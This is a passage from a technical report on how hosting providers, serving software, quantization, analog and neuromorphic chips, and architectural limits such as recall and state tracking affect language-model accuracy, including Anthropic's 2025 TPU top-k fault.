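where *a* is the model's long-run average on a correctly working reference, *b* is the constant gain or loss from this set-up, and each *e* is the random error of one run. If the errors are independent with standard deviation *σ*, their average has a standard deviation of *σ*/√*n*. With a *σ* of 6 points, that is 1.5 points after 16 runs and 0.75 after 64. The systematic term *b* stays the same however many runs there are.

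Pape and colleagues ran every test with 12 random seeds. The DeepSeek model on Ollama scored 61.87 with every seed, 16.6 points below the reference. Repeating the test on Ollama alone would not have revealed this gap. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 left the gaps between engines almost unchanged.

Repeating a greedy run on an unchanged set-up doesn't average out rounding errors, because the errors are the same every time. To average them out, a tester has to vary something that changes the arithmetic, such as the batch size, or sample at a temperature above zero. To find a systematic loss, the tester has to compare the set-up with a second one that is known to work.

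### One model from many hosts

Most users of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, send requests to a company that hosts the model and chooses the chips, the engine and the settings. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models, launched the Endpoint Accuracy Index to measure how much of a model's accuracy each host preserves. Artificial Analysis runs the official weights itself, following the developer's instructions, and reports each host's score as a percentage of the score from its own run.

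The index averages scores from three tests. The first covers tool calling, in which a model requests an action from other software, such as a search. The second has 250 hard academic questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and the third has 25 questions that each require reading about 100,000 tokens of documents. According to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, each test runs 3 to 25 times per host, and a host counts as below the reference only if its whole 95 percent confidence interval is below 100 percent.

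*Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) rated 24 of 103 hosted versions of six models below the reference. If all 103 had matched the reference, chance would have put only two or three below it. The other 79 don't necessarily match it. The confidence interval on the overall score was typically about 4 points either way, so a host could lose 3 percent of a model's accuracy and usually still pass.

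The size of the loss depends on the model. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* shows that scores for OpenAI's open-weight model, released in August 2025, ranged from 78 to 104 percent of the reference across 15 hosts. For Moonshot's newer Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* gives a range of 95 to 101 percent across 11 hosts.

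Most of the causes Artificial Analysis identified when it launched the index have little to do with arithmetic. Some hosts of GLM-5.2 limited answer length so tightly that the model ran out of space before it finished reasoning, and the strictest hosts scored half the reference score or less on the academic questions. With gpt-oss-120b, the main problem was tool calling. A model writes a tool call as text in a set format, which the host's software has to recognise and pass on. If the software misreads the format, even a correctly written call fails. Some hosts scored 22 percent on the tool-calling test, against 37 percent for the reference. Other hosts produced far less reasoning than the reference at the same requested setting.

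*Verifying gpt-oss implementations* (Kundel, 2025), OpenAI's guide for hosts, explains why gpt-oss was especially easy to implement incorrectly. The model uses a new conversation format called harmony. It can call tools partway through its chain of thought, so the host has to return that reasoning to the model with the next request. OpenAI also released most of the weights in MXFP4, a compact number format that existing engines needed new code to handle.

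A software fault fully accounted for one low score that month. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reported Artificial Analysis's first results for gpt-oss-120b on the 2025 AIME. The median score over 32 runs was 93.3 percent at six hosts and 80 percent at Microsoft Azure. A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure was using an old version of vLLM that ignored the requested reasoning level and always used "medium". Microsoft updated the software, and Azure's score rose to 93.3 percent. The lowest score, 36.7 percent, was from CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed versions of models, so it was probably not running the same weights.

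Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, found that the host was the largest source of variation in its results for open models. It tested several models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts. Some hosts returned empty or unfinished answers, or cut answers off at a lower limit than they advertised. Others rejected requests because too many had arrived. In this experiment, Epoch AI counted requests that still failed after up to three retries as wrong answers, so part of the gap between hosts reflects unreliable service rather than worse answers. It also found that changing how a model was split across GPUs had a small but measurable effect.

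A host can do badly on one test and normally on another, so a single test can miss some of the losses. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, publishes scores for each one. *So you want to use OpenRouter?* (Moustafa, 2026) reproduces its September results for 32 hosts of DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek's own service scored 90.2 percent on GPQA Diamond and 81.3 percent on a tool-calling test with an airline setting. Sail Research scored only 70.8 percent on GPQA Diamond, but its 75.2 percent on tool calling was typical of the other hosts. DigitalOcean scored low on both, at 75.3 and 58.4 percent.

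Developers have begun to supply such tests themselves. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the Kimi Vendor Verifier, which Moonshot, the company that develops the Kimi models, released with K2.6. Users had reported unexpectedly low scores, and Moonshot traced many of them to the wrong sampling settings. It made its own service enforce a temperature of 1.0 in reasoning mode, but then found other differences between its service and outside hosts' services.

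The verifier has six parts. The first checks that the host enforces the right settings. A five-minute test of reading text in pictures catches basic faults in image handling, and a second image test checks how the host prepares pictures for the model. The fourth part uses problems from the 2025 AIME and allows up to 98,304 tokens per answer, because short answers can hide damage from quantization and faults in the stored record of earlier tokens. The last two parts test tool calls and long programming tasks. The whole set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models so that they can find faults before release. That may help explain why Kimi K3's scores vary so little between hosts, but hosts also had more experience with open models by 2026.

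### The top-k fault on Anthropic's TPU servers

A host that controls both the model and the servers can also serve less accurate answers without noticing. Anthropic later explained that three separate faults made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The first, which was unrelated to the type of chip, sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. The other two were on TPU servers. The second fault was a bad configuration that made unsuitable tokens too probable, so Thai or Chinese characters occasionally appeared in answers to English questions. The third was in the compiler, the program that turns Anthropic's code into instructions for the TPU.

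The compiler fault affected the step where the server picks the next token. Claude is too large for one chip, so each chip holds only some of the token probabilities, and the chips must work together to find the highest. Claude calculated these probabilities in BF16, but the part of the TPU that processes them works natively in FP32, so the compiler was allowed to convert some operations to FP32 to save time. As a result, two operations that should have agreed on the most probable token sometimes used slightly different numbers.

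Differences in numerical precision can make serving software drop the most probable token. As a simplified example, suppose one operation calculates the highest token probability as 0.4109 in FP32, while another uses the same probability rounded to BF16, which is about 0.4102. If the software keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.4109, it discards the most probable one. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and added a workaround.

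In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the code to fix the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, which it thought was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in another operation, approximate top-k, which quickly finds the most probable tokens. It is supposed to make mistakes only among the least likely of these, where they hardly matter, but for certain batch sizes and model configurations it returned completely wrong results and could leave out the most probable token.

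The fault was hard to find because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same code gave correct results on CPUs. Anthropic confirmed that the fault had affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it had also affected Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, but could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4. The company reversed the change, then switched to an exact version of top-k and moved more operations to FP32, accepting a small loss of speed.

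Anthropic's benchmarks, safety tests and trial releases to small groups of servers failed to reveal the problem. Anthropic blames its reliance on noisy evaluations and Claude's tendency to recover from isolated mistakes. The routing fault at first affected about 0.8 percent of requests to Sonnet 4. Even if accuracy on those requests had fallen by half, the overall score would have dropped by at most 0.4 percentage points, too little to notice on most tests. The people affected would have noticed, especially because their follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the servers its customers use.

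### Separating the chip from the software

Comparisons between hosts can't show how much the chip matters, because hosts with different chips usually have different software and settings too. The causes described so far divide roughly as follows:

| Cause | Where it arises | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits that group or round additions differently | Chip | Scatter |
| Kernels, batch size, number of GPUs | Software, tuned to the chip | Scatter |
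| Compiler fault | Software for one kind of chip | Loss |
| Coarser number format | Host's choice, limited by what the chip supports | Scatter, or loss if the format is too coarse |
| Extra start token, repetition penalty | Engine's defaults | Loss |
| Short answer limit, ignored reasoning setting, misread tool calls | Host's configuration | Loss |
| Timeouts and rejected requests | Host's capacity | Loss, if the tester counts them as wrong |

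The compiler fault is the hardest to classify. The TPU's circuits worked as designed, and a correct program on the same chip gave correct results, so the fault was in the software. But customers whose requests went to Anthropic's NVIDIA GPUs would not have encountered it. Changing chips therefore exposes a buyer to possible faults in the new chip's software, even if the hardware itself has almost no effect on accuracy.

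Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova host gpt-oss-120b on chips they designed themselves, and in November 2026 they reached 92, 90 and 99 percent of the reference. The lower scores of Cerebras and Groq may not be due to their chips. Epoch AI had found that Cerebras cut answers off below its advertised limit, which could lower its score on any chip. Groq's median on the 2025 AIME rose from 86.7 to 93.3 percent in the five days between Willison's two reports, almost certainly because of a change in software. Google Vertex and Together AI had the two lowest scores in the November comparison, 78 and 81 percent.

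Published research often leaves out the information needed to separate these causes. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 papers from major conferences between 2023 and 2025 that ran open-weight language models. Of the 2,257 that came without code, only 36 percent named the inference engine. More than a quarter of the papers' GitHub repositories contained code but no list of the software versions it needed. When two papers that omit these details report scores a point or two apart for different models, a reader often can't tell whether the models or the software caused the difference.

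## What happens on chips unlike ordinary graphics processors?

Moving a model between NVIDIA, AMD and Google chips changes how its calculations are rounded but not its weights. Other hardware requires bigger changes because it may store only low-precision numbers, compute with electric currents instead of digits, or lack efficient circuits for some of a transformer's operations. Whether a capability survives then depends on how much the model was changed to run on the chip and how much it was retrained afterward.

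### Fewer bits per weight

Quantization is the smallest of these changes, and many hosts use it on ordinary GPUs too. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, 8 in an 8-bit format and 4 in a 4-bit format. Chips spend much of their time fetching weights from memory, so smaller weights also speed up answers.

A simple method gives each group of weights a step size *s* and rounds every weight *w* to the nearest multiple of it:

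*ŵ* = *s* × round(*w* / *s*), where *s* = *m* / (2ᵇ⁻¹ − 1)

Here *m* is the largest weight in the group, ignoring its sign, and *b* is the number of bits. Suppose *m* is 0.70 and the weight to be rounded is 0.234. With 4 bits, the step is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1, so the weight becomes 0.2. With 8 bits, the step is 0.70 / 127, or about 0.0055, and the weight becomes 0.2315. A single very large weight can make rounding much less accurate for the rest of its group. If *m* were 7.0, the 4-bit step would be 1 and the weight of 0.234 would become zero. Engineers therefore keep the groups small. MXFP4, the format OpenAI used for gpt-oss, has a separate scale for every 32 weights and spaces its values more finely near zero.

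Engineers often also quantize the activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. These change with every input, so a scale that suits one token may not suit the next. Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) tested this at IBM in *Analog Foundation Models*, using Llama-3.2-1B, which averaged 45.5 percent on nine benchmarks before quantization. With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, it averaged 41.2 percent when the software recalculated the activation scale for each token, but only 27.4 percent when the scale was fixed.

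Losses also vary by task. Phi-3-mini, a larger model in the same study, fell from 79.9 to 74.8 percent on GSM8K with 4-bit weights and recalculated scales, but only from 91.1 to 90.3 percent on ARC-Easy, a set of simple multiple-choice science questions. Losses can be much larger on long inputs. *Does Quantization Affect Models' Performance on Long-Context Tasks?* (Mekala et al., 2025) tested five models with inputs of more than 64,000 tokens. The 8-bit versions lost about 0.8 percent on average, while some 4-bit versions lost up to 59 percent, and losses tended to be larger when the input was not in English. Losses also depended on the model. With one 4-bit method, Llama-3.1 70B lost 32 percent on a task where Qwen-2.5 72B lost almost nothing. Long inputs may be harder because the model has to find one passage among thousands of tokens, and small errors can make it pick the wrong one.

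Long reasoning has held up surprisingly well under quantization, even though errors have many tokens in which to occur. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) found almost no loss on mathematics, science and programming tests with 8-bit weights and activations, or with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. At lower precision, accuracy fell, especially on difficult problems. *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio and colleagues, 2024) found that performance fell most in languages with non-Latin scripts. Automatic tests may understate the loss. In Japanese, they showed an average drop of 1.7 percent, while human judges reported a drop of 16 percent.

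### Training on other digital chips

A company can also train a model from scratch on chips other than NVIDIA's. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs. In 2025 Huawei described Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion weights trained on 8,192 of Huawei's own Ascend chips. Huawei reported that its scores were competitive with those of much larger models. *SpikingBrain* (2025) describes models of 7 and 76 billion weights developed on GPUs from MetaX, a Chinese chipmaker.

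Companies have trained capable models on several kinds of digital chip, but they also used different data and designs, so these examples can't show whether the chip affected the models' abilities. A proper test would be to train the same architecture on the same data on two kinds of chip, with several runs on each to account for different random starting weights. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a large language model, and it would be very expensive. The chip's effect is probably small, because each training step uses a random sample of the data, which should introduce far more variation than the rounding differences between two correctly working chips.

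The choice of chip can matter more in practical ways. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Ascend chips but switched to NVIDIA chips after persistent technical problems. A developer with slower or less reliable chips may also have to train a smaller model, or train it for less time, which would make it less capable. Another developer with enough working chips of the same kind could avoid this loss.

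### Analog chips

An analog in-memory chip stores each weight as the conductance of a tiny component, which is how easily current flows through it. The chip applies the inputs as voltages. The current through each component is its conductance times the voltage, and currents that flow into the same wire add up, so each wire delivers a whole sum of products at once:

*I*ⱼ = Σᵢ *G*ᵢⱼ *v*ᵢ

where *v*ᵢ is an input voltage, *G*ᵢⱼ a conductance and *I*ⱼ the current in wire *j*. The weights never have to travel from memory to a processor, which saves time and energy. But the chip can't set a conductance exactly, so every stored weight is slightly wrong, and the errors differ from one chip to the next.

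Büchel and colleagues took an existing noise profile of a real 64-core chip and used it to simulate the effect of such errors on Phi-3-mini. Scores are in percent, and the figures after ± show the spread over ten random draws of the noise:

| Test | Original model | With chip noise | With chip noise, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.9 | 58.5 ± 8.1 | 71.4 ± 1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.4 | 63.3 ± 1.6 | 65.1 ± 0.3 |
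| HellaSwag (common sense) | 83.5 | 73.4 ± 6.6 | 80.6 ± 0.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 91.1 | 89.0 ± 1.1 | 89.8 ± 0.3 |
| Average of nine tests | 70.0 | 62.0 | 66.2 |

Each random draw of noise represents a newly programmed chip. A spread of 8.1 points on GSM8K means two chips of the same design, loaded with the same weights, could easily score ten points apart. Noise also made the model less safe, lowering the share of harmful requests it refused from 82 percent to 73 percent.

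Büchel and colleagues had the original model generate 20 billion tokens of text, less than 1 percent of the amount used in its first training. On this text, they trained a copy to reproduce the original's token probabilities while they added random noise to the copy's weights. They also clipped the largest weights after every step so that the rest could use more of the available range of conductances, which helped even more than the noise. The work took about 230 hours on 96 older NVIDIA GPUs. The table probably understates the benefit of retraining, because only the retrained model was limited to 8-bit inputs and outputs. The retrained model's refusal rate for harmful requests rose back to 81 percent.

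Earlier analog studies of large language models had stopped at 1 to 3 billion weights, according to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026). In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) have since tested models with 8 billion weights on a cluster of 16 physical chips. The analog circuits did the matrix multiplications with stored weights, and digital hardware did the rest. Llama-3-8B, which had no special training for noise, fell from 74.8 to 51.2 percent on GSM8K. LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model, fell only from 70.2 to 62.8 percent. It starts from masked text and fills in many positions over several passes, so it can leave an uncertain word until it has more context.

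The two models differ in training data as well as design, but Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in much smaller models that they matched for size and training. At 125 million weights, noise raised the prediction error by 0.75 percent in the left-to-right model and 0.19 percent in the diffusion model. The effect of changing chips can therefore depend on the architecture, so a loss measured with a transformer may not apply to a model of another design.

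*Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) describes a way to adapt a model without retraining every weight for each new use. Li, Wu and Chen keep the original weights fixed on the analog arrays and train only a small added set, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They applied it to Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights, and their method of reducing input errors improved the results under noise.

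### Spiking chips

Neuromorphic chips imitate some features of the brain. Each unit stays idle until it receives a signal, called a spike, and has its own memory beside it. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), one Intel Loihi 2 chip can hold up to a million artificial neurons, and its spikes can carry a number instead of just an on-or-off signal. Intel's Hala Point system contains 1,152 of these chips.

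Transformers suit this hardware poorly because attention uses a growing record of earlier tokens. In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used a model with 370 million weights, nearly all of which take one of three values. Instead of attention, it has a recurrent layer that carries a fixed-size memory from one token to the next. They converted the trained model to whole-number arithmetic without further training, and it averaged 39.8 percent on six tests, compared with 39.6 percent before. A transformer of the same size scored 41.1 percent.

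The conversion preserved the score, but the model wasn't very capable to begin with. Four of the six tests offer about four choices per question and two offer two, so guessing would average about 33 percent. The accuracy figures also come from a GPU simulation of the chip's arithmetic, although checks on a real Loihi 2 matched it closely. Even small numerical changes could lower accuracy sharply. The chip's number format couldn't represent a constant of 0.000001 in one of the model's formulas, so the researchers raised it to 0.001. This was harmless with 16-bit activations, but with 8-bit ones it reduced the ARC-Easy score from 40.3 to 26.8 percent, close to the roughly 25 percent expected from guessing on that test.

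Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, trained the same model on 4 billion more tokens to make more of its activations zero, which lets the chip skip work. This cut the multiplications per token by more than half, and the average score on four tests fell from 41.9 to 41.2 percent. The average for a version with 2.7 billion weights fell further, from 50.6 to 48.5 percent. The speeds given for the sparse models on Loihi 2 are projections.

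Models that communicate through true spikes are less developed. *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (2026) reports that its models predict text clearly worse than ordinary networks, and it includes no measurements on physical neuromorphic chips. In *SpikeToken*, Diez and Ghawaly (2026) consider current neuromorphic hardware insufficient for language models of practical size. There is still no good evidence on whether such chips could support the abilities of a large model.

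### A model built into the chip

The Toronto company Taalas makes chips with one model's weights wired into the circuits. Its first, the HC1, runs only Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. According to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), a new model requires a new chip, but only two of the chip's more than 100 layers have to change, and Taalas says it can complete a design in about two months. AMD agreed in August 2026 to buy the company.

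Taalas fitted the model onto the chip by storing its weights as a mix of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers, and acknowledges "some quality degradations relative to GPU benchmarks". *Taalas HC1*, by a contractor who worked on the chip's evaluation, says this quantization "clearly impacts model quality". The loss comes from the coarse number format, and the wiring shouldn't reduce accuracy because the circuits are digital. The second chip will use a standard 4-bit format and is meant for models of about 20 billion weights. The built-in weights are fixed, but customers can fine-tune the model with a small added set of weights, as on the analog chips.

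### Thompson's evolved circuit

All of these systems began as a model that someone could copy. By contrast, *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996), by Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex, describes a circuit that depended on the particular piece of silicon it ran on. Thompson used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose wiring engineers can set with a string of bits. The circuit had to tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by giving a steady high voltage for one and a low voltage for the other.

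Thompson gave the circuit a 100-cell corner of the chip and no clock. A clock normally keeps a digital circuit in step. Timing a tone without one is hard because the cells switch in billionths of a second, while even the faster tone takes a ten-thousandth of a second to repeat. Thompson had a computer search for a solution rather than designing one himself. The computer generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, loaded each onto the real chip, played the tones and measured how well the output separated them. It then bred the best strings together, with occasional random changes, and repeated the process for about 5,000 generations over two to three weeks.

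The final circuit did the task almost perfectly. To find out which cells it needed, Thompson fixed the output of each at a constant value, and about two-thirds made no difference. But a few of the remaining cells affected performance even though no wire connected them to the output. They must have influenced the others in some other way, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, so an ordinary wiring diagram would not have explained how the circuit worked.

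Thompson then loaded the same string into a different region of the chip. The circuit's performance fell by about 7 percent, although popular accounts sometimes make the failure sound total. Another member of the evolved population worked almost perfectly in the new region, and about 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. The circuit worked only over the range of about 10 degrees Celsius in which it had evolved.

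The circuit depended on its particular piece of silicon because evolution had tested candidates only there and could select for any physical quirk that helped. Digital engineers normally prevent this with clocks and clear voltage thresholds, which hide small differences between components. Thompson later tested each candidate on several chips kept under different conditions, to favour circuits that did not depend on one chip's quirks. Büchel and colleagues' noise training works in a similar way, since a model trained with different weight errors at every step can't rely on any one set.

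### Capabilities that depend on speed

Two chips can produce exactly the same text and still differ in what a system can do with it, because some tasks have a deadline. If a chip takes *t* seconds to produce its first token and then writes *r* tokens per second, the number of tokens it can write before a deadline of *D* seconds is roughly

*N* = *r* × (*D* − *t*)

*Taalas HC1* reports that Llama 3.1 8B runs at about 17,000 tokens per second on the Taalas chip and 600 on Groq's. If each chip takes 0.1 seconds to start and a question needs 3,000 tokens of reasoning, the Taalas chip would finish the reasoning in under 0.3 seconds and Groq's in 5.1 seconds. Only the Taalas chip would meet a 2-second deadline. Groq's might well score higher on a test with no time limit, because the Taalas model uses less precise weights.

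Live conversation requires quick responses, since people typically reply within a fraction of a second and a long silence sounds like a fault. A robot that corrects its grip ten times a second has a tenth of a second for each decision. For a 500-token input, Abreu and colleagues estimate that their recurrent model on Loihi 2 would produce its first token in 99 milliseconds. A transformer of similar size on an NVIDIA chip made for small devices took 659 milliseconds, which would be too slow for that robot. Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, suggests that robots that must react quickly may benefit from hardware dedicated to one algorithm, while shared servers may not.

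Extra time can also make up for some of the accuracy lost on unusual hardware. Büchel and colleagues let their models generate several answers to each mathematics problem and choose the best, which closed 3.6 points of the gap between the noisy version of Llama-3.2-1B and the original. On Feng and colleagues' cluster, increasing LLaDA's passes from 256 to 512 raised its GSM8K score from 62.8 to 71.2 percent, but each answer took 5.6 seconds instead of 2.8, which would be too slow for a 4-second deadline.

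### The hardware lottery

Chips also influence which models people build. In *The Hardware Lottery*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2020) argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example is deep neural networks, which became dominant only after 2012, although researchers had worked out the essential training method by the 1980s. That year, a network trained on GPUs, chips first developed for video games, won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. An idea that runs badly on current chips looks worse in experiments, so fewer researchers work on it, and manufacturers then have little reason to build chips for it.

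Abreu and colleagues' results show how much the choice of chip can affect such a comparison. On an NVIDIA H100, their recurrent model generated about 13 tokens per second for a single user, and a transformer of the same size generated about 22. They estimate that the recurrent model would generate 41.5 on Loihi 2, using about a twenty-fifth as much energy per token as on the H100. A researcher with only the H100 would have preferred the transformer for its speed. But the transformer was also slightly more accurate, so its advantage wasn't only due to hardware.

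The argument is hard to prove for any particular architecture, because nobody can rerun the history of the field with different chips. Architectures also influence chip design. Chipmakers now design for transformers because customers use them, and some chips, like the HC1, have a single transformer fixed in silicon. New hardware can still lead to new designs. Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) describes transformer-like models adapted to the company's probabilistic chip, in which each unit connects to only 16 others. The company says they use less than a hundredth of the energy that GPUs need. Few architectures have had such help, so a design may perform poorly in GPU experiments because it has had too little computing time and engineering effort.

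## What can one architecture compute that another cannot?

Some differences between architectures would remain on any hardware, because they come from how much a network can store and how many steps it can take before it produces an output. A linear recurrent network can't look up an arbitrary item in a long enough list. A transformer probably can't follow a long enough series of changes in a single pass through its layers, which produces one token.

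### Two kinds of memory

In a transformer's attention layer, each token produces three vectors (lists of numbers): a query, a key and a value. To compute its output at position *i*, the layer compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens up to *i*. It turns the results into weights with softmax, the formula that also turns token scores into probabilities, and takes a weighted average of the values:

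*w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*d*)

*y*ᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ

Here *d* is the length of a key, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If one key fits the query much better than the rest, its token gets nearly all the weight, and the layer returns that token's value almost unchanged. Attention can therefore pick out one token among thousands, but the layer has to store the key and value of every earlier token.

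A linear recurrent network reads the text in order and keeps a memory of fixed size. In many recent designs the memory is a matrix *S*, which each token updates as follows:

*S*ₜ = *S*ₜ₋₁ *A*ₜ + *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ

*y*ₜ = *S*ₜ*q*ₜ

The term *v*ₜ*k*ₜᵀ is a grid of numbers that stores the value under its key, so a query equal to the key retrieves the value. The transition matrix *A*ₜ changes the existing memory, for example by fading it. The network is called linear because the update only multiplies the old memory and adds to it. This lets a chip multiply the transition matrices in groups and process a long text in parallel during training. Older recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, have nonlinear updates that are much harder to parallelize.

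Recurrent layers have much less memory than attention layers on long inputs. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI in which three of every four layers are recurrent and the fourth uses attention. Each recurrent layer, of a type called Gated DeltaNet, has 30 heads (parts that work side by side), and each head has a memory of 96 × 192 numbers. The whole layer therefore holds 552,960 numbers, or about 1.05 MiB in a 16-bit format. A full attention layer with 32 heads stores 8,192 numbers for every token, which comes to 512 MiB at about 32,000 tokens. It stores as much for 67 tokens as the recurrent layer can hold in total.

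Engineers can shrink attention's memory too. In this example, sharing keys and values between heads reduces it to 128 MiB, and then limiting attention to the latest 4,096 tokens reduces it to 16 MiB. The second change has a drawback similar to that of a recurrent memory, because the layer can no longer look up older tokens.

### The limit on recall

Suppose a network reads a list of *m* ones and zeros, is then given a position, and must output the digit at that position. If its memory has *s* bits, the memory can be in at most 2ˢ states. There are 2ᵐ possible lists, so if *m* is larger than *s*, at least two lists must leave the memory in the same state. The network will then output the same digit for both lists at a position where they differ, so one of the outputs will be wrong.

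This proof doesn't depend on how the network works or how much training it has had, but it does depend on the order of the text, because a network that sees the question before the list only has to store one item. The proof also applies only to perfect recall. A network that stores half the list and guesses the rest would still be right 75 percent of the time.

A single recurrent layer in Olmo Hybrid has about 8.8 million bits of memory, far more than the text of a 32,000-token prompt contains. Interference between stored items is likely to cause errors long before the layer runs out of bits. If two keys overlap, a query for one also returns part of the other's value. Perpendicular keys don't overlap, but at most *d* vectors with *d* entries can all be perpendicular to each other. A head with 96-number keys can therefore hold at most 96 values without interference, although a network can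 tolerate some interference and spread items over many heads.

### Tracking five variables

State tracking means following how a situation changes through a series of updates. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) uses a light switch as a simple example. To know whether the light is on, you only need to know whether the number of flips was odd or even, a property called parity. The order of the flips does not matter.

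The order does matter in a program that repeatedly swaps five variables:

| Program line | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| a, c = c, a | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| c, e = e, c | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| a, b = b, a | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The variable *a* ends up as 1. If the first and third swaps changed places, it would end up as 4. A person with a pencil can follow any number of these swaps by tracking the current five values. The values have only 120 possible arrangements, so seven bits of memory are enough. The same problem arises when a reader follows pieces in a chess game or works out a phrase like "the child of the enemy of Ann", an example from *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023).

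A transformer has a fixed number of layers. It could apply one swap per layer, but a long enough program would have more swaps than the transformer has layers.

### Circuits of fixed depth

A faster method might still exist. Computer scientists use circuits to study questions like this one, about how far a calculation can be done in parallel. A circuit consists of simple gates, such as AND, OR and NOT. Some circuits also have majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, so it measures how many steps must happen one after another.

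TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input. The circuits can use majority gates, and each gate can take any number of inputs, but the number of gates can't grow faster than some power of the input length. These circuits can multiply two long numbers. In NC1, each gate takes at most two inputs, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length, so doubling the input adds only a fixed number of steps.

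Tracking swaps is in NC1. To follow 1,024 swaps, a circuit can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs to get 512 rearrangements, combine those in pairs to get 256, and so on. It finishes after ten rounds, and 2,048 swaps would take eleven.

According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026), a fixed-depth transformer can only solve problems in TC0. The proof replaces each part of a layer with a small circuit. Attention requires averages over the whole input, which majority gates can compute in a fixed number of steps, so a fixed number of layers gives a circuit of fixed depth. The result assumes that the model's numerical precision, in bits, is proportional to the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to give every position its own number.

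In the 1980s the computer scientist David Barrington proved that tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC1. A simple conversion turns any other NC1 problem into a series of rearrangements, so a fixed-depth circuit that could track five objects through series of every length could solve everything in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class. If the two classes are different, no fixed-depth transformer can track the five objects at every length.

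Five is the smallest number of objects for which this works. Rearrangements of four or fewer objects form a solvable group, which roughly means that one can break the task into stages of ordinary counting. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) explains that such tasks are in TC0. The task cannot be broken down this way for five or more objects.

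Most researchers believe that TC0 and NC1 are different, but nobody has proved it. *Ceiling of a Task* (September 2026) still treats it as a standard conjecture. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, nobody even knows whether TC0 contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. In November 2026 Anthropic proved that VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic problems, are different. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) calls this the field's most important result of the year so far, but explains that it doesn't provide a technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

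Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't determine the length at which a particular transformer will fail. A transformer that combined swaps in pairs would need only a few more layers each time the program doubled in length, so a deep model could in principle handle quite long programs. Real models also have a maximum input length, while the theorem is about inputs of every length.

### How a negative eigenvalue makes a swap

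Many linear recurrent networks can't track state, even though updating memory token by token seems well suited to the task. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* showed that Mamba, a widely used design, is confined to the complexity class TC0, like the transformer. In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) proved that most linear recurrent networks then in use couldn't even compute parity for inputs of every length.

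To see why, suppose the light switch's memory is a single number *h*, with 0 for off and 1 for on. Each flip should replace *h* with 1 − *h*, so the network must multiply *h* by −1 and add 1. Most designs allowed only multipliers from 0 to 1. With those multipliers, a long run of identical flips makes the memory either settle toward one value or keep growing. At finite precision, the network eventually can't distinguish an odd number of flips from an even one.

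When the memory is a matrix, the eigenvalues of the transition matrix play the role of the multiplier. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose line it leaves unchanged. In Gated DeltaNet, the transition matrix is

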